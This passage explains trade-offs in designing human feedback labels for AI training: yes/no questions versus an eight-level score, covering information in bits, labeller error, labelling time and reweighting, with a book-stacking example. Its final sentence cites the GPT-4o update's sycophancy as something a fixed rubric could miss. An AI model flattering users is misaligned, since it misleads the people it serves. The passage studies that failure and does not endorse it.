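The questions can carry less than m bits because their answers overlap. In the book-stacking example, a pile that has fallen over can't have flush edges, so only six of the eight patterns are possible, which lowers the limit to 2.58 bits. Labellers may also let one overall impression decide all their answers. With an error rate of 14%, three questions about unrelated, evenly balanced qualities would convey about 1.25 bits. If all three measured the same quality, they would convey about as much as three labels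 of that quality, which is at most 0.8 bits.

Answering three questions takes longer than giving a single yes/no label, but not always much longer. If an attempt lasts 30 seconds and each answer takes 2 seconds, three questions raise the total from 32 seconds to 36. For a two-second clip, they double the total from 4 seconds to 8. An eight-level score needs only one decision, so it may be quicker for short clips.

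Yes/no answers are also easier to interpret than a score. A 5 on an eight-level scale could mean a crooked pile or a torn cover, while three yes/no answers show which it was. If the designer later decides that damage matters more, they can apply new weights to the old answers, whereas an overall score would need new labels. But yes/no questions can't record how crooked a pile is unless the designer adds another question with a stricter threshold.

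A list of questions also misses anything nobody thought to ask about, while a labeller giving an overall score can still take it into account. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, so a rubric based on its existing tests would have left sycophancy out too.
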